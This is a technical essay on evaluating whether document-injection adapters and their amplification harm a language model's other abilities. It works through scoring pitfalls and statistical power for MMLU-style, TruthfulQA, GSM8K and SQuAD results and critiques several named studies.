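Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on that family of models, gives an MMLU score of 56.1% for the instruction-tuned version with 2 billion parameters. By this formula, the model can answer about 41% of the questions without guessing. An adapter that made it lose a tenth of those answers would lower the score by only 3.1 points, because lucky guesses would replace a quarter of the lost answers. An open-answer test would show the full loss of 4.1 points.

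The formula is only a rough guide, since models don't guess evenly. Many choose certain letters more often than others. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3 gave A the highest probability for both orderings of the same list. This bias matters most when the model rates several options about equally, and *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) suggests that models may often rate more than one option as correct.

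An adapter can strengthen or weaken a model's preference for an answer letter without affecting its knowledge. Suppose an adapter slightly raises the score of "A" on each of 1,000 questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The model might lose 24 questions where the correct answer is B, C or D and gain 16 where it is A. Accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points, even though the letter preference changed 40 answers between right and wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct letter would reveal this.

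A more thorough remedy is to ask each question four times, rotating the options by one place each time, and add up each option's logits over the four versions. Each option then appears once beside each letter, so a constant bonus for "A" goes to all four options equally and cancels out.

Other details of the prompt also affect the score. Google's researchers ran MMLU with 12 combinations of formatting and scoring method, and the standard deviation was 2.1 points for Gemma 2 2B and 6.9 for Mistral 7B. An adapter that makes a model handle one format better or worse could therefore move the score by several points, especially on Mistral.

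### The 26-question test

Cheng and colleagues applied letter scoring to 26 MMLU-style questions covering mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, literature, geography and computing. They repeated the test after injecting each of ten unrelated conflict documents.

| Setting | Average right answers out of 26 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23 | 88.5% |
| Plain adapter | 23.6 | 90.8% |
| Selective boosting | 22.9 | 88.1% |
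| Conflict-aware boosting | 23.0 | 88.5% |

The paper concludes that selective amplification does not degrade other capabilities. The table supports this for these questions, since the boosted models average almost exactly as many right answers as the base model. The result is harder to extend to other questions, because each question is worth 3.8 points and the 95% interval around the base score is about ±12 points by the normal approximation, or 71% to 96% by the Wilson method.

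Comparing each question with and without the adapter would give a narrower interval for the change, but Cheng and colleagues do not publish which answers changed. Even if none of the 23 right answers changed under any document, the exact 95% limit would allow an adapter to turn up to 15% of right answers wrong on questions of this kind. Using ten documents doesn't help much, because all ten were tested on the same 26 questions.

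The questions also seem much easier than those in MMLU, the benchmark they imitate. If the base model was Gemma-2B, as in most of these experiments, it scored 88.5% on these questions but 56.1% on MMLU. A ceiling effect is therefore likely, with the right letters so much more probable than the others that moderate damage leaves the score unchanged.

Comparing the boosted settings only with the base model could also hide harm from boosting. Both settings match the base model but score 2.7 and 2.3 points below the plain adapter. The plain adapter may have improved how the model handles the format, and boosting may have undone that gain by harming something else. Over ten documents, the gap is six or seven answers out of 260, which a single fragile question could account for.

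### TruthfulQA

The result is very different on *TruthfulQA*, at least for one of the two models tested. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. For example, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. To make the test hard, the researchers dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly and wrote more based on what they had learned.

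In MC1, the original multiple-choice format of TruthfulQA, the program computes the probability of each complete answer and picks the highest, so the model doesn't choose among letters. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes MC1 as having four or five options in total, while the TruthfulQA team's *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* describes one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Guessing would score between 17% and 25%, depending on the number of options.

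A model that reliably prefers the popular falsehood will score below chance here. Lin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in 2021 scored below chance on a related multiple-choice measure.

Cheng and colleagues used 200 of the questions and averaged over three unrelated conflict documents:

| Setting | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.5% | 65.5% |
| Plain adapter | 28.0% | 66.7% |
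| Selective boosting | 23.3% | 67.5% |
| Conflict-aware boosting | 20.2% | 68.0% |

Gemma-2B answered 63 questions correctly without an adapter and about 40 with conflict-aware boosting, a net loss of over a third of its right answers. The fall is 11.3 points. If the two runs were independent samples of 200 answers, its standard error would be

√( 0.315 × 0.685/200 + 0.202 × 0.798/200 ) = 4.3 points

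The fall is therefore about 2.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.009). Pairing the answers by question would probably strengthen the result. If the adapter flipped 20% of them, the paired standard error would be 3.1 points and the fall would be 3.7 standard errors. The paired and unpaired standard errors would be equal only if about 39% of the answers flipped.

However, none of these figures includes the uncertainty from the choice of documents, and there were only three. If the loss varied between documents with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined standard error would be about 5.2 points and the fall would shrink to 2.2 standard errors. The simplest correction for 12 comparisons (three adapter settings, two models, and both TruthfulQA and GSM8K) also requires a p-value below about 0.004, and the unpaired p-value is above that.

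The Gemma scores fall with every step from no adapter to the strongest boost, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Real damage from amplification would produce this pattern, although the three steps share the same questions and documents and so aren't independent confirmations. The plain adapter's loss of 3.5 points is less than one unpaired standard error and could easily be noise. On balance, there is good evidence that strong boosting harms Gemma-2B on this test, but a rerun with 20 documents and all 817 questions would provide much better evidence.

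Mistral's score rose 2.5 points, about half an unpaired standard error. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 12, so the table doesn't rule out damage to Mistral.

### Do adapters favour the popular answer?

Cheng and colleagues also wrote 20 questions with counterintuitive answers. The base model answered 60% of them correctly, and conflict-aware boosting lowered this to 44%. They think the disturbance from the adapter pushes the model towards the more probable, intuitive answer, so it does harm only when the right answer is less probable. They call this a structural artefact, not a general loss of capability, because the MMLU-style, word-problem and SQuAD scores hold up.

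The fall from 60% to 44% is about three questions out of 20, or roughly one unpaired standard error. It is weak evidence by itself, and is useful mainly because it is in the same direction as the Gemma result on TruthfulQA.

The explanation also leaves "more probable" unclear. Greedy decoding selects the model's most probable answer, so the true answer was the most probable one for the base model on the 12 counterintuitive questions it got right. The intuitive answer can have been more probable only in some other sense, such as being more common in ordinary text. Chat training may have taught the model to resist common misconceptions, and the adapter may partly undo this training. The TruthfulQA team does find that chat training makes models considerably more truthful, but nobody has tested whether document adapters reverse this effect.

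The adapter probably pushes Gemma systematically towards certain kinds of answer. Random noise would be a simpler explanation, and would hurt Gemma most on questions where the true answer is barely ahead, but noise alone would not easily produce a fall this large. If chance is 20% and the adapter replaced some of Gemma's choices with random ones, it would have to randomize nearly all of them to lower the score from 31.5% to 20.2%. Sampling error in the two scores means the required share could be somewhat smaller, but disruption on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the steady results on the 26 exam questions.

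That push may not be towards misconceptions, because the true and false options in TruthfulQA also differ in style. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that has two options per question, matched in length and format where possible. On that version, *judging by the cover* still reached 68.9%, against 50% for guessing, using only six surface features such as word count, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. An adapter that made a model prefer short, flat assertions could therefore change its TruthfulQA score without changing its beliefs about the facts being tested. A shift in style could also raise one model's score and lower another's, which would fit the contrast between Mistral and Gemma, though Cheng and colleagues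 attribute that contrast to how strongly each model's adapter disturbs its answers to unrelated questions.

The content of the documents is another possible cause. All three contradicted well-known facts, and an adapter that makes a model assert one falsehood might make it slightly more likely to assert others. No null documents with true statements were tested, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

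Three inexpensive checks would narrow things down:

- Record which false option the model moves to. If the adapter favours misconceptions, most of the new errors will be the popular falsehood, whereas noise would spread them over the false options.
- Use matched control questions. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia in the same form. Boosting should leave the scores on these alone if it affects only misconceptions.
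- Repeat the test with documents that contain only true statements, at the same boost.

Until someone does this, "otherwise preserved" is too strong a conclusion. It relies heavily on a test of 26 easy questions, which could miss a loss as large as the one on TruthfulQA, and on a set of word problems whose size Cheng and colleagues do not state. Other adapters have also done badly on TruthfulQA. Among them, the directly trained adapters of Pletenev and colleagues scored lower on MMLU too, so the harm in their case extended beyond counterintuitive questions.

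### How a program marks a mathematics answer

Mathematics problems usually have no answer options, so guessing rarely works. The model writes a solution, and the scoring program extracts the final number. For example, a problem might ask, "A shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens and sells 17 pens. How many are left?" A good solution computes 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 17 = 43. Whether the model's answer is marked correct can depend on several things besides arithmetic.

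Scoring programs can fail to extract the right answer from a model's reply. Many take the last number, so if the reply ends with "so there are 43 left, enough for 2 classes", they extract 2 instead of 43. Others search for a number after a set phrase and find nothing if the adapter has changed the model's wording.

The token limit can also affect the score. If the program cuts a reply off after "5 × 12 = 60", it takes the last number, 60, as the answer and marks it wrong, even though every step so far was right. A reply of just "43" is too short to be cut off. Under a tight limit, an adapter that shortens replies can therefore raise the score without improving the model's arithmetic.

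Prompting affects how much working a model writes and how it presents the answer. In the standard five-shot version of GSM8K, the prompt begins with five worked examples that demonstrate both. Without examples, both depend on the model's default behavior, which an adapter may change.

Finally, most tests give no credit for partial reasoning. A model that plans the solution correctly but gets the last subtraction wrong scores the same as one that writes nonsense. Small losses of reliability at each step can therefore add up. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of such problems. If an adapter lowers the rate per step to 93%, the model solves 69.6%, a drop of nearly 8 points.

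The effect is much smaller for a weak model. A model that gets each step right 63% of the time solves 9.9% of five-step problems, and the same loss of 2 points per step lowers that to 8.4%. This is a floor effect, a milder form of the problem with the film adapters, where the base score was almost zero.

### Word problems and GSM8K

Cheng and colleagues tested on their own set of word problems and on 200 problems from GSM8K. They averaged the GSM8K scores over three unrelated conflict documents.

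| Setting | Own word problems | GSM8K, Gemma-2B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| Plain adapter | 83.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Selective boosting | 82.0% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| Conflict-aware boosting | 80.0% | 13.8% | 11.3% |

Every adapter raised the score on the study's own word problems by 5 to 8 points. A document saying that the French capital has moved does not teach arithmetic, so the gain is either noise or a change in how the model presents its answers. A confidence interval can't be calculated because the number of problems is unknown, and the base score of 75.0% is consistent with either 20 or 200. The boosted adapters scored 1 and 3 points lower than the plain one, and they also scored lower than it on the 26 exam questions. If the plain adapter's gain came from answer format, these differences may be early signs of damage from boosting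 that a comparison with the base model would miss.

Neither Gemma's nor Mistral's change on GSM8K is distinguishable from noise. Gemma gained up to 3.8 points (about 1.2 unpaired standard errors), and Mistral lost 2.2 points with the plain adapter (about 0.7 standard errors).

The bigger problem is that the base scores of 10.0% and 13.0% are less than half of what these models can do with standard prompting. *Gemma 2* reports five-shot GSM8K scores of 24.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 39.6% for Mistral 7B. The comparison is not exact. Those scores are for the pretrained versions, while Cheng and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones, which Google's researchers expect to do better on few-shot tests, if anything.

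Cheng and colleagues attribute Mistral's score to a "minimal prompting setup". Their general evaluation settings also limit replies to 64 tokens. If that limit applied to GSM8K, it would have cut off many solutions, since multi-step problems often need more than 64 tokens of working. It would also explain why Gemma's score rose, if the adapter shortened its replies. A sample of the raw replies would show whether the limit affected the scores.

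Gemma's base score was 10%, so the test could not show a loss of more than 10 points. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), which compares types of document adapter, reports a much larger difference on GSM8K, where the model scored about 92% with a narrow MLP adapter and only about 60% with a very wide one.

Small losses in points can also be large losses in proportion. Mistral's loss of 2.2 points is 17% of the problems it had solved. The same proportional loss under standard prompting would lower a score of 39.6% by 6.7 points. The unpaired 95% interval for Mistral's change runs from −8.5 to +4.1 points, and a change at the lower end would mean losing almost two thirds of the problems the model could solve.

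The same proportional loss takes far fewer problems to detect when the base score is higher. Suppose an adapter lowers the model's score by a fifth. At a base score of 10%, the loss is 2 points, and if 5% of answers flip between right and wrong, the evaluator needs about 970 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems for an 80% chance of detecting it. At a base score of 40%, the loss is 8 points, and about 140 problems are enough even if 12% of answers flip. Two hundred problems would therefore have been reasonable under standard prompting but were far too few under the prompting used here.

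### An adapter that learned only a format

Besides making scores misleading, a change of format can make a model's answers wrong. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) trained low-rank adapters for two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 and 235 billion weights, on worked multiplications. Each adapter learned one method from roughly 1,000 correct synthetic solutions: column multiplication, splitting a number into parts (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), or rounding and correcting. They tested each adapter on the same 144 new problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so a short token limit is unlikely to explain the results.

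| Model | Comparisons | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 432 | 1 | 113 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 432 | 4 | 117 |

Without an adapter, the models solved 49.3% and 57.6% of these problems in text form. With adapters trained only on correct arithmetic, they lost about half of those correct answers.

To test whether the particular methods caused the harm, Balter and colleagues trained another adapter on text laid out like a worked solution but without any method's intermediate arithmetic. Its effects on correctness were also almost all harmful. They conclude that pushing a model towards an artificial style of solution disrupts its own, better-tuned way of choosing a method.

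This is evidence that training on format alone can reduce correct arithmetic, but it doesn't show by how much, because Balter and colleagues give no counts for the style-only adapter. Training on solutions without intermediate arithmetic may simply teach the model to skip its working, rather than disrupt its choice of method. In the method adapters' errors, Balter and colleagues found no dropped carries, and the recurring fault was a missing partial product (12 cases on the smaller model and 8 on the larger).

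These adapters held no documents, and their training text was much closer to the test than a page about Lyon is to GSM8K. A document adapter might still have a similar effect, because many are trained on questions followed directly by short answers, which also trains the model to answer without working through the problem. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the length of solutions with and without the adapter, then repeating the test with worked examples in the prompt. If the drop in accuracy disappears once the model writes out its steps, the adapter has changed how the model answers without damaging its arithmetic.

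That is still collateral damage for anyone whose own prompts don't include such examples. When a program fails to find the letter in "The answer is B", a reader can still see the answer. But a reader who sees 60 pens instead of 43 has received a wrong answer, even if the model could have worked out the right one.

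## Extractive question answering and reading comprehension

In a reading test, the prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to find the right words, without recalling a fact or working anything out. Document adapters could plausibly harm this skill, because a hypernetwork like Doc-to-LoRA learns to make adapters for a model with no document in its prompt. Nothing in that training rewards an adapter for preserving the model's reading ability.

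Reading comprehension is usually tested with extractive question answering. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* by paying online workers to write over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span, a run of words copied from the paragraph. One paragraph explains that precipitation forms as small droplets collide with rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud. For the question "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?", the reference answer is "within a cloud".

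### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives 1 point if the model's answer is the same as the reference and 0 otherwise. The scoring code distributed by Hugging Face puts both in lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing them.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

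F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model answers "They collide within a cloud". Dropping the article "a" leaves four words in the answer and two in the reference, "within" and "cloud". Both reference words appear in the answer, so recall is 2/2 = 1 and precision is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, while exact match is 0. SQuAD's test questions have about three reference answers each. According to *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016), each question's score is the answer's F1 with the best-matching reference, and the final score is the average over all questions.

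F1 penalizes long answers even when they are right. Tang and colleagues give the example of a question about what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident. The reference answer, "her nose", gets 1.0, but "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" gets only 0.33. A wrong answer that names her ankle gets 0.22 because it contains the word "her", which puts it only 0.11 below the long correct answer.

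F1 can rise while a model's answers get worse. Charakorn and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, given SQuAD passages in its prompt, with the same model using Generative Adapter, an earlier hypernetwork that encodes the passage in weights. They used ROUGE-L, which is similar to token F1 but counts shared words only if they appear in the same order. With Generative Adapter, ROUGE-L F1 was higher (0.632 against 0.519), but recall was far lower (0.643 against 0.919). The answers were shorter, which raised precision, but they contained fewer of the reference answers' words.

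### One dataset, several tests

A SQuAD score for an adapted model can measure different things, depending on what the adapter stores and whether the prompt includes the passage.

| Document in the adapter | Passage in the prompt? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| The passage itself | No | Recall of the injected passage |
| The passage itself | Yes | Recall and reading together |
| An unrelated document | Yes | Retained reading ability |
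| An unrelated document | No | Retained general knowledge |

Only a test with an unrelated document in the adapter and the passage in the prompt shows whether the adapter damages reading.

Charakorn and colleagues' main SQuAD result, 82.5% of the base model's open-book score, measures recall of the injected passage. They also tested general knowledge by replacing each passage with either the sentence "You are a useful assistant" or a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens, then asking the same SQuAD questions.

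| Method | Assistant sentence | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with this text in its prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter made from this text | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| Adapter distilled directly from this text | 0.211 | 0.203 |

The Doc-to-LoRA adapters lowered the score by 52% and 28%. Charakorn and colleagues used at most 500 questions per dataset. With 500 independent questions, the two drops would be at least 4.7 and 2.2 unpaired standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger one. The directly distilled adapters did not lower the score, which suggests that the harm comes from the hypernetwork rather than from adapters in general. The drops are good evidence that an adapter can do collateral damage even without boosting. However, a change in answer length may explain part of the drop, and the test did not measure reading, because no prompt contained the passage.

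### A score in the wrong row

Cheng and colleagues include SQuAD in a summary table of capabilities that the model retains after boosting. The table reports an F1 of 69.96 with no adapter and 69.57 with selective boosting, but has no score for the plain adapter. These scores suggest that a boosted adapter lowers the model's reading comprehension by only 0.4 F1 points.

Elsewhere in the paper, the text gives the same 69.96 to the "baseline (no scaling)", which is the plain adapter. The two labels can't both be right, and the scores that Charakorn and colleagues published for Gemma-2-2B help to settle which is wrong:

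| Set-up | Charakorn and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter, no passage | About 20 | – |
| No adapter, passage in the prompt | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Plain adapter made from the passage, no passage in the prompt | About 72 | 69.96, if the text is right |

The 69.96 in Cheng and colleagues' table almost certainly belongs one row lower. Without an adapter, the model should score about 20, or about 87 if it can see the passage. The 69.96 fits neither, but it is very close to the plain adapter's score after storing the passage. Cheng and colleagues also used the official Doc-to-LoRA evaluation code, which injects each question's own passage, and they contrast the 86.8 with what an "adapter-only approach" can reach.

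According to the table's caption, the scores come from adapters made from unrelated documents. If the passages were in the prompt, the table would test whether the model kept its reading comprehension. But then the plain adapter would have lowered the score from about 87 to 70, which would be evidence of severe damage.

The results more likely mean that selective boosting at β = 1.75 does little harm to the model's recall of an injected passage, and that the larger drops at higher boost factors are also losses of this recall. This doesn't show whether a model with a boosted adapter can still read some other passage, so Cheng and colleagues' claim that general capabilities survive has to depend on their other tests.

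### Adapters that improve reading of any document

Pulici and colleagues did test unrelated adapters with the passage in the prompt, though without boosting. They used 150 Wikipedia articles from six fields, such as law and biology, and a language model wrote 12 questions and answers about each article. For each article, they trained a rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the text and eight of the questions. They kept the other four questions for testing, of which three asked for facts and one was true-or-false.

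With the article in the prompt, the base model had an F1 of 0.504, and the article's own adapter raised it to 0.822. An obvious explanation is that the adapter had stored the article, so the model could draw on its weights as well as the prompt. To check this, Pulici and colleagues swapped in adapters trained on other articles and calculated how much of the gain remained:

share = (score with another adapter − base score) / (score with own adapter − base score)

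In one experiment with 30 articles, the base model scored 0.510, random adapters averaged 0.750 and the articles' own adapters 0.818. Random adapters therefore produced 78% of the gain that the articles' own adapters did (0.240/0.308). In a larger comparison, over 26 collections of at least 16 articles, this share was 82%, with an interval of 77% to 87%. When the adapter came from another article in the same field, the share was 88%, and the interval reached 100%.

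Most of the improvement therefore had nothing to do with the article. The random adapters recovered only 2% of the gain in fill-in-the-blank recall, so they hadn't supplied the missing facts. Pulici and colleagues conclude that every adapter in their set had learned to extract answers from whatever text it was given.

Open-book scores can give the same false impression when adapters are merged. For collections of 16 or more articles, merged adapters kept 87% to 89% of the open-book gain but only 12% to 16% of the fill-in-the-blank gain, and the intervals for the latter include zero. Training one adapter on all the articles together kept 94% of the fill-in-the-blank gain, so a single adapter can store that many articles.

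The results for different training texts show how far reading scores and recall can diverge:

| Text used in training, alongside the questions | Open-book F1 | Closed-book F1 | Change in fill-in-the-blank recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0.504 | 0.320 | – |
| The article | 0.822 | 0.399 | +0.094 |
| A rewrite in neutral prose | 0.708 | 0.419 | +0.097 |
| A template with six facts | 0.649 | 0.443 | +0.034 |
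| None | 0.773 | 0.426 | −0.132 |

The open-book scores aren't strictly comparable, because the adapters trained on rewrites and templates were tested with those texts in the prompt. The last row is the most important for collateral damage. The adapters trained on questions alone, whose loss of recall was described earlier, scored almost as high as those trained on the article and far higher than the base model. The open-book test alone would have shown a gain of 27 points and no sign of harm.

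Closed-book F1 would not have revealed the problem either. These adapters scored 0.426 without the text, against 0.320 for the base model, probably because the questions were in the same format as the training questions and F1 favours answers in the expected form. The fill-in-the-blank test used a format that none of the adapters had been trained on. Some of the 0.132 loss could therefore come from the model retaining the facts but handling unfamiliar prompts badly, which would still affect anyone who uses such prompts.

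### Better reading or better formatting?

Pulici and colleagues tested the base model with the adapters' training template instead of the chat format it was built for. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from training on this template. They also checked whether answer length distorted their scores, but only across adapters. They published no answer lengths comparing the adapters with the base model, so a large part of the rise from 0.504 to 0.822 could come from shorter answers.

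Answer format doesn't always fully explain a change in score. Tang and colleagues gave models the correct passages in the prompt and had a language model judge whether each reply contained the right answer, whatever its length. Adding the general adapter described earlier raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 28.3% to 47.3%, while adapters made from the passages themselves raised it to only 40.0%. Practice can therefore help a small model find and combine facts in its prompt. The benefit varied a lot, though. With the general adapter, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 57.0% to 54.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA but rose from 67.3% to 73.0% on HotpotQA.

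A gain of this size can easily hide damage, whatever its source. Suppose the base model finds the right phrase for 90 of 100 questions but wraps it in a full sentence, so that each correct answer gets an F1 of 0.5. If wrong answers get zero, the model scores 45. With an adapter attached, it finds the right phrase for only 80 questions but writes nothing else, so it scores 80. The score rises by 35 points even though the model misreads ten more passages.

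Such a loss may appear in Pulici and colleagues' true-or-false questions, where answer length should matter much less. With the article in the prompt, the base model answered the true-or-false question correctly for 148 of 150 articles (98.7%), and the articles' own adapters did so for 140 (93.3%). If the adapters corrected neither of the base model's two errors, eight answers changed from right to wrong and McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.008. If they corrected both, p = 0.04. The loss is probably real, but this is one of many comparisons in the study. It disappears in the average because F1 on the factual questions rose so much.

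These adapters were trained on the article being tested, so the loss isn't strictly collateral damage. Pulici and colleagues give one relevant figure for unrelated adapters. They tested 120 adapters, each on 30 articles it had not been trained on, and the adapters answered the true-or-false question about each article correctly 96.8% of the time. The base model's score on those 30 articles isn't published. If it got all 30 right, the adapters lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and if it got 29 right, they didn't lower it. The 3,600 answers come from only 30 questions, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

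### Testing whether a model can still read

A sound test of whether an adapter preserves reading comprehension needs questions that the model can't answer without the passage. Gemma-2-2B scores about 20 on SQuAD without seeing the passages, so some of its correct answers may come from memory. Tang and colleagues avoided this by writing 600 questions about news articles from 2025, after their models' training data ended. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.8% of them correctly without the article and 69.8% with it, which leaves plenty of room for gains or losses. The passages should also be new to the hypernetwork. Charakorn and colleagues trained theirs partly on questions from SQuAD and two other reading datasets, so even its adapters for unrelated documents might push the model towards the style of answer that scores well on those datasets.

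The base model and the adapted model need the same prompt, with the chat format the base model expects and a few worked examples of short answers. If the adapter's advantage disappears with these examples in the prompt, it came mostly from learning the answer format. A general question-answering adapter like Tang and colleagues' is a useful second control.

The evaluator then attaches null-document adapters, matched to the target adapter and boosted by the same factor, and asks about passages unrelated to any of the injected documents. The target adapter goes through the same test. Three groups of questions are needed, and each should have its own score:

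| Group | Text in the prompt | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | A paragraph saying that precipitation falls under gravity | What causes precipitation to fall? | Gravity |
| Unanswerable | A paragraph mentioning a 1937 whaling treaty but not its name | What was the name of the 1937 treaty? | Not stated |
| Contradicting the adapter | Last year's invoice, with a price of €10, while the adapter holds a new price list that says €12 | What price is on the invoice? | €10 |

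The treaty question comes from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0. The dataset added 53,775 questions that their paragraphs don't answer, each written so that the paragraph contains a plausible wrong answer. For the treaty question, that answer is the "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a law from 1940. About half of all wrong answers to such questions, from both people and software, exactly matched the plausible one.

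Unanswerable questions matter because adapters can make a model stop saying that it doesn't know, as Pletenev and colleagues found in their recall experiments. The original SQuAD has almost no unanswerable questions, so it can't detect this change and may even score it as an improvement. Suppose an adapter raises F1 on answerable questions from 80 to 85 but lowers the share of unanswerable questions the model correctly refuses from 60% to 30%. With equal numbers of each, the combined score falls from 70 to 57.5, while a test with only answerable questions shows a 5-point gain.

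A combined score can also mislead in the other direction. SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks for declining an unanswerable question, so a system that declined every question would score 48.9 on the test set. The combined score might therefore understate the damage from an adapter that makes a model decline too often. The prompt also has to give the model the option to decline, and the scoring program has to recognize different ways of declining. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of 100 sampled "unanswerable" questions did have an answer in the paragraph, so even a perfect reader would probably score below 100%.

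The invoice question tests whether the adapter overrides the text the model is supposed to read. The injected price list may be correct, but the question is about the invoice, so answering "€12" is a misreading. Boosting seems most likely to do harm here, since its purpose is to make the model favor the injected document's answer over a competing one. Tang and colleagues tested 900 questions with false passages, but they put the same passage in the adapter and the prompt, so the two never conflicted. The adapter made the model more likely to follow the passage. If the prompt had contained a different claim, the same effect could have made the model less likely to follow the prompt.

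Models don't always follow their prompts even without an adapter. When Cheng and colleagues put a contradicting document in Gemma-2B's prompt, with no instruction to trust it, the model gave the document's answer to only 63.8% of the medium and deep conflict questions. The evaluator should therefore also ask the invoice question with no adapter and with null adapters, and count how often each model answers "€10", "€12" or something else. A rise in "€12" answers that appears only with the price-list adapter is damage from the document's content. If null adapters also lead to fewer "€10" answers, adapters in general are weakening the model's reading.

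For all three groups, it is best to report precision, recall and answer length along with F1. Brevity doesn't affect recall, but a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole passage. In an unusual experiment, Charakorn and colleagues put the question in the adapter and only the passage in the prompt. Recall was 0.587 but precision was just 0.044, because the model wrote long replies that happened to include the answer. A language-model judge avoids the length problem but makes other errors. Tang and colleagues' judge disagreed with human graders on 3.3% of 300 answers, which is more than a 2-point equivalence margin. If the judge's errors favour one model's style of answer, they won't cancel out, so someone should read the answers whose marks changed.

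## How damage grows as the adapter is amplified

A score at one boost factor doesn't show what would happen at a slightly higher one. An adapter that lowers the model's accuracy by one point at β = 1.75 might lower it by two points or by twenty at β = 2. To find out, the evaluator has to test a range of boost factors.

### A strength sweep

In a strength sweep, the evaluator makes each adapter once, leaves A and B unchanged, and asks the same questions at several boost factors β, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Plotting the results against β gives one curve for benefit (how often the model gives the document's answer to questions about the document) and one for accuracy on unrelated questions. Repeating the sweep with a matched null document gives two more curves.

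| Adapter | Document's questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Target document | Document's answers should become more common | Accuracy falls if the content or the boosting does harm |
| Null document | Document's answers should stay rare | Accuracy falls if adapters in general do harm |

At any β, the gap between the two curves for unrelated questions is the harm that depends on the document's content. The earlier analysis that split a nine-point loss into four parts compared these curves at only two values of β.

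The series of adapter strengths should start at 0, where every answer must match the base model's, and run past the setting intended for use, to show whether that setting is close to a steep drop in performance. It should also include strengths between 0 and 1, because the plain adapter may already be stronger than it needs to be. With selective boosting, setting β to 0 in the selected layers doesn't restore the base model, because the rest of the adapter stays on. The evaluator should instead scale the whole adapter from 0 to 1, then amplify only the selected layers above 1.

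### Why answers can hold steady and then change

With greedy decoding, the model's answer changes only when another answer scores higher. Suppose that a plain adapter (β = 1) raises a wrong answer's score by 3 relative to the right one's, and that this increase is proportional to β. If the right answer has a lead of m in the base model, the adapted model gets the question wrong once 3β exceeds m. The threshold is β = 0.5 for a lead of 1.5, β = 1.5 for a lead of 4.5, and β = 2.5 for a lead of 7.5. For a very famous fact with a lead of 15, it is β = 5.

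The shape of the accuracy curve therefore depends on how large the leads are in the test set. If all the questions are easy, the curve can stay flat up to a high β and then fall quickly. Recording the lead, or the probability of the right answer, shows the disturbance before any answer changes.

For each of the 194 conflict questions in KID-Bench, Cheng and colleagues looked for the smallest of eight strengths, from 1 to 4, at which selective boosting produced the document's answer. The average threshold was 1.26 for light conflicts and 1.50 for deep ones, with a long tail of questions that needed 2.5 or more. They don't report the same search on unrelated questions, which would find the smallest β at which each right answer is lost.

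Average loss, the quantity that training minimises, changes more smoothly than accuracy, but it needn't grow in a straight line either. If the adapter changes the weights by δ, the loss on any set of text is approximately

loss(β) ≈ loss(0) + β(g · δ) + ½β²(δᵀHδ)

where g is the slope of the loss at the original weights and H is its curvature. For text that the model has already learned well, g is close to zero, so the β² term dominates. For a new document, g is large and the β term dominates. *PaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a way to train a model on one task after another, derives this asymmetry for single training steps: halving a step halves the progress on the new task but cuts forgetting to a quarter. In reverse, a β of 1.75 would multiply the benefit by 1.75 and the harm by 3.06, while a β of 3 would multiply them by 3 and 9. This is only a rough guide for boosting, since the approximation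 assumes small changes and a finished adapter multiplied by 3 may not be small.

Depth adds another source of curvature. In a toy network where each layer multiplies its input by 1 and an adapter raises that to 1 + 0.1β, six adapted layers increase the output by 77% at β = 1 and by 383% at β = 3, about five times as much. With one adapted layer, the increase only triples, from 10% to 30%. *SCALE* (2025), a study of enlarging language models for further training, derives an upper bound on forgetting that grows exponentially as fewer of the lower layers preserve their original function. Later layers can also dampen a disturbance, as *LoRAtorio* (2025) argues for image-generation adapters, so the effect of depth has to be measured for each model.

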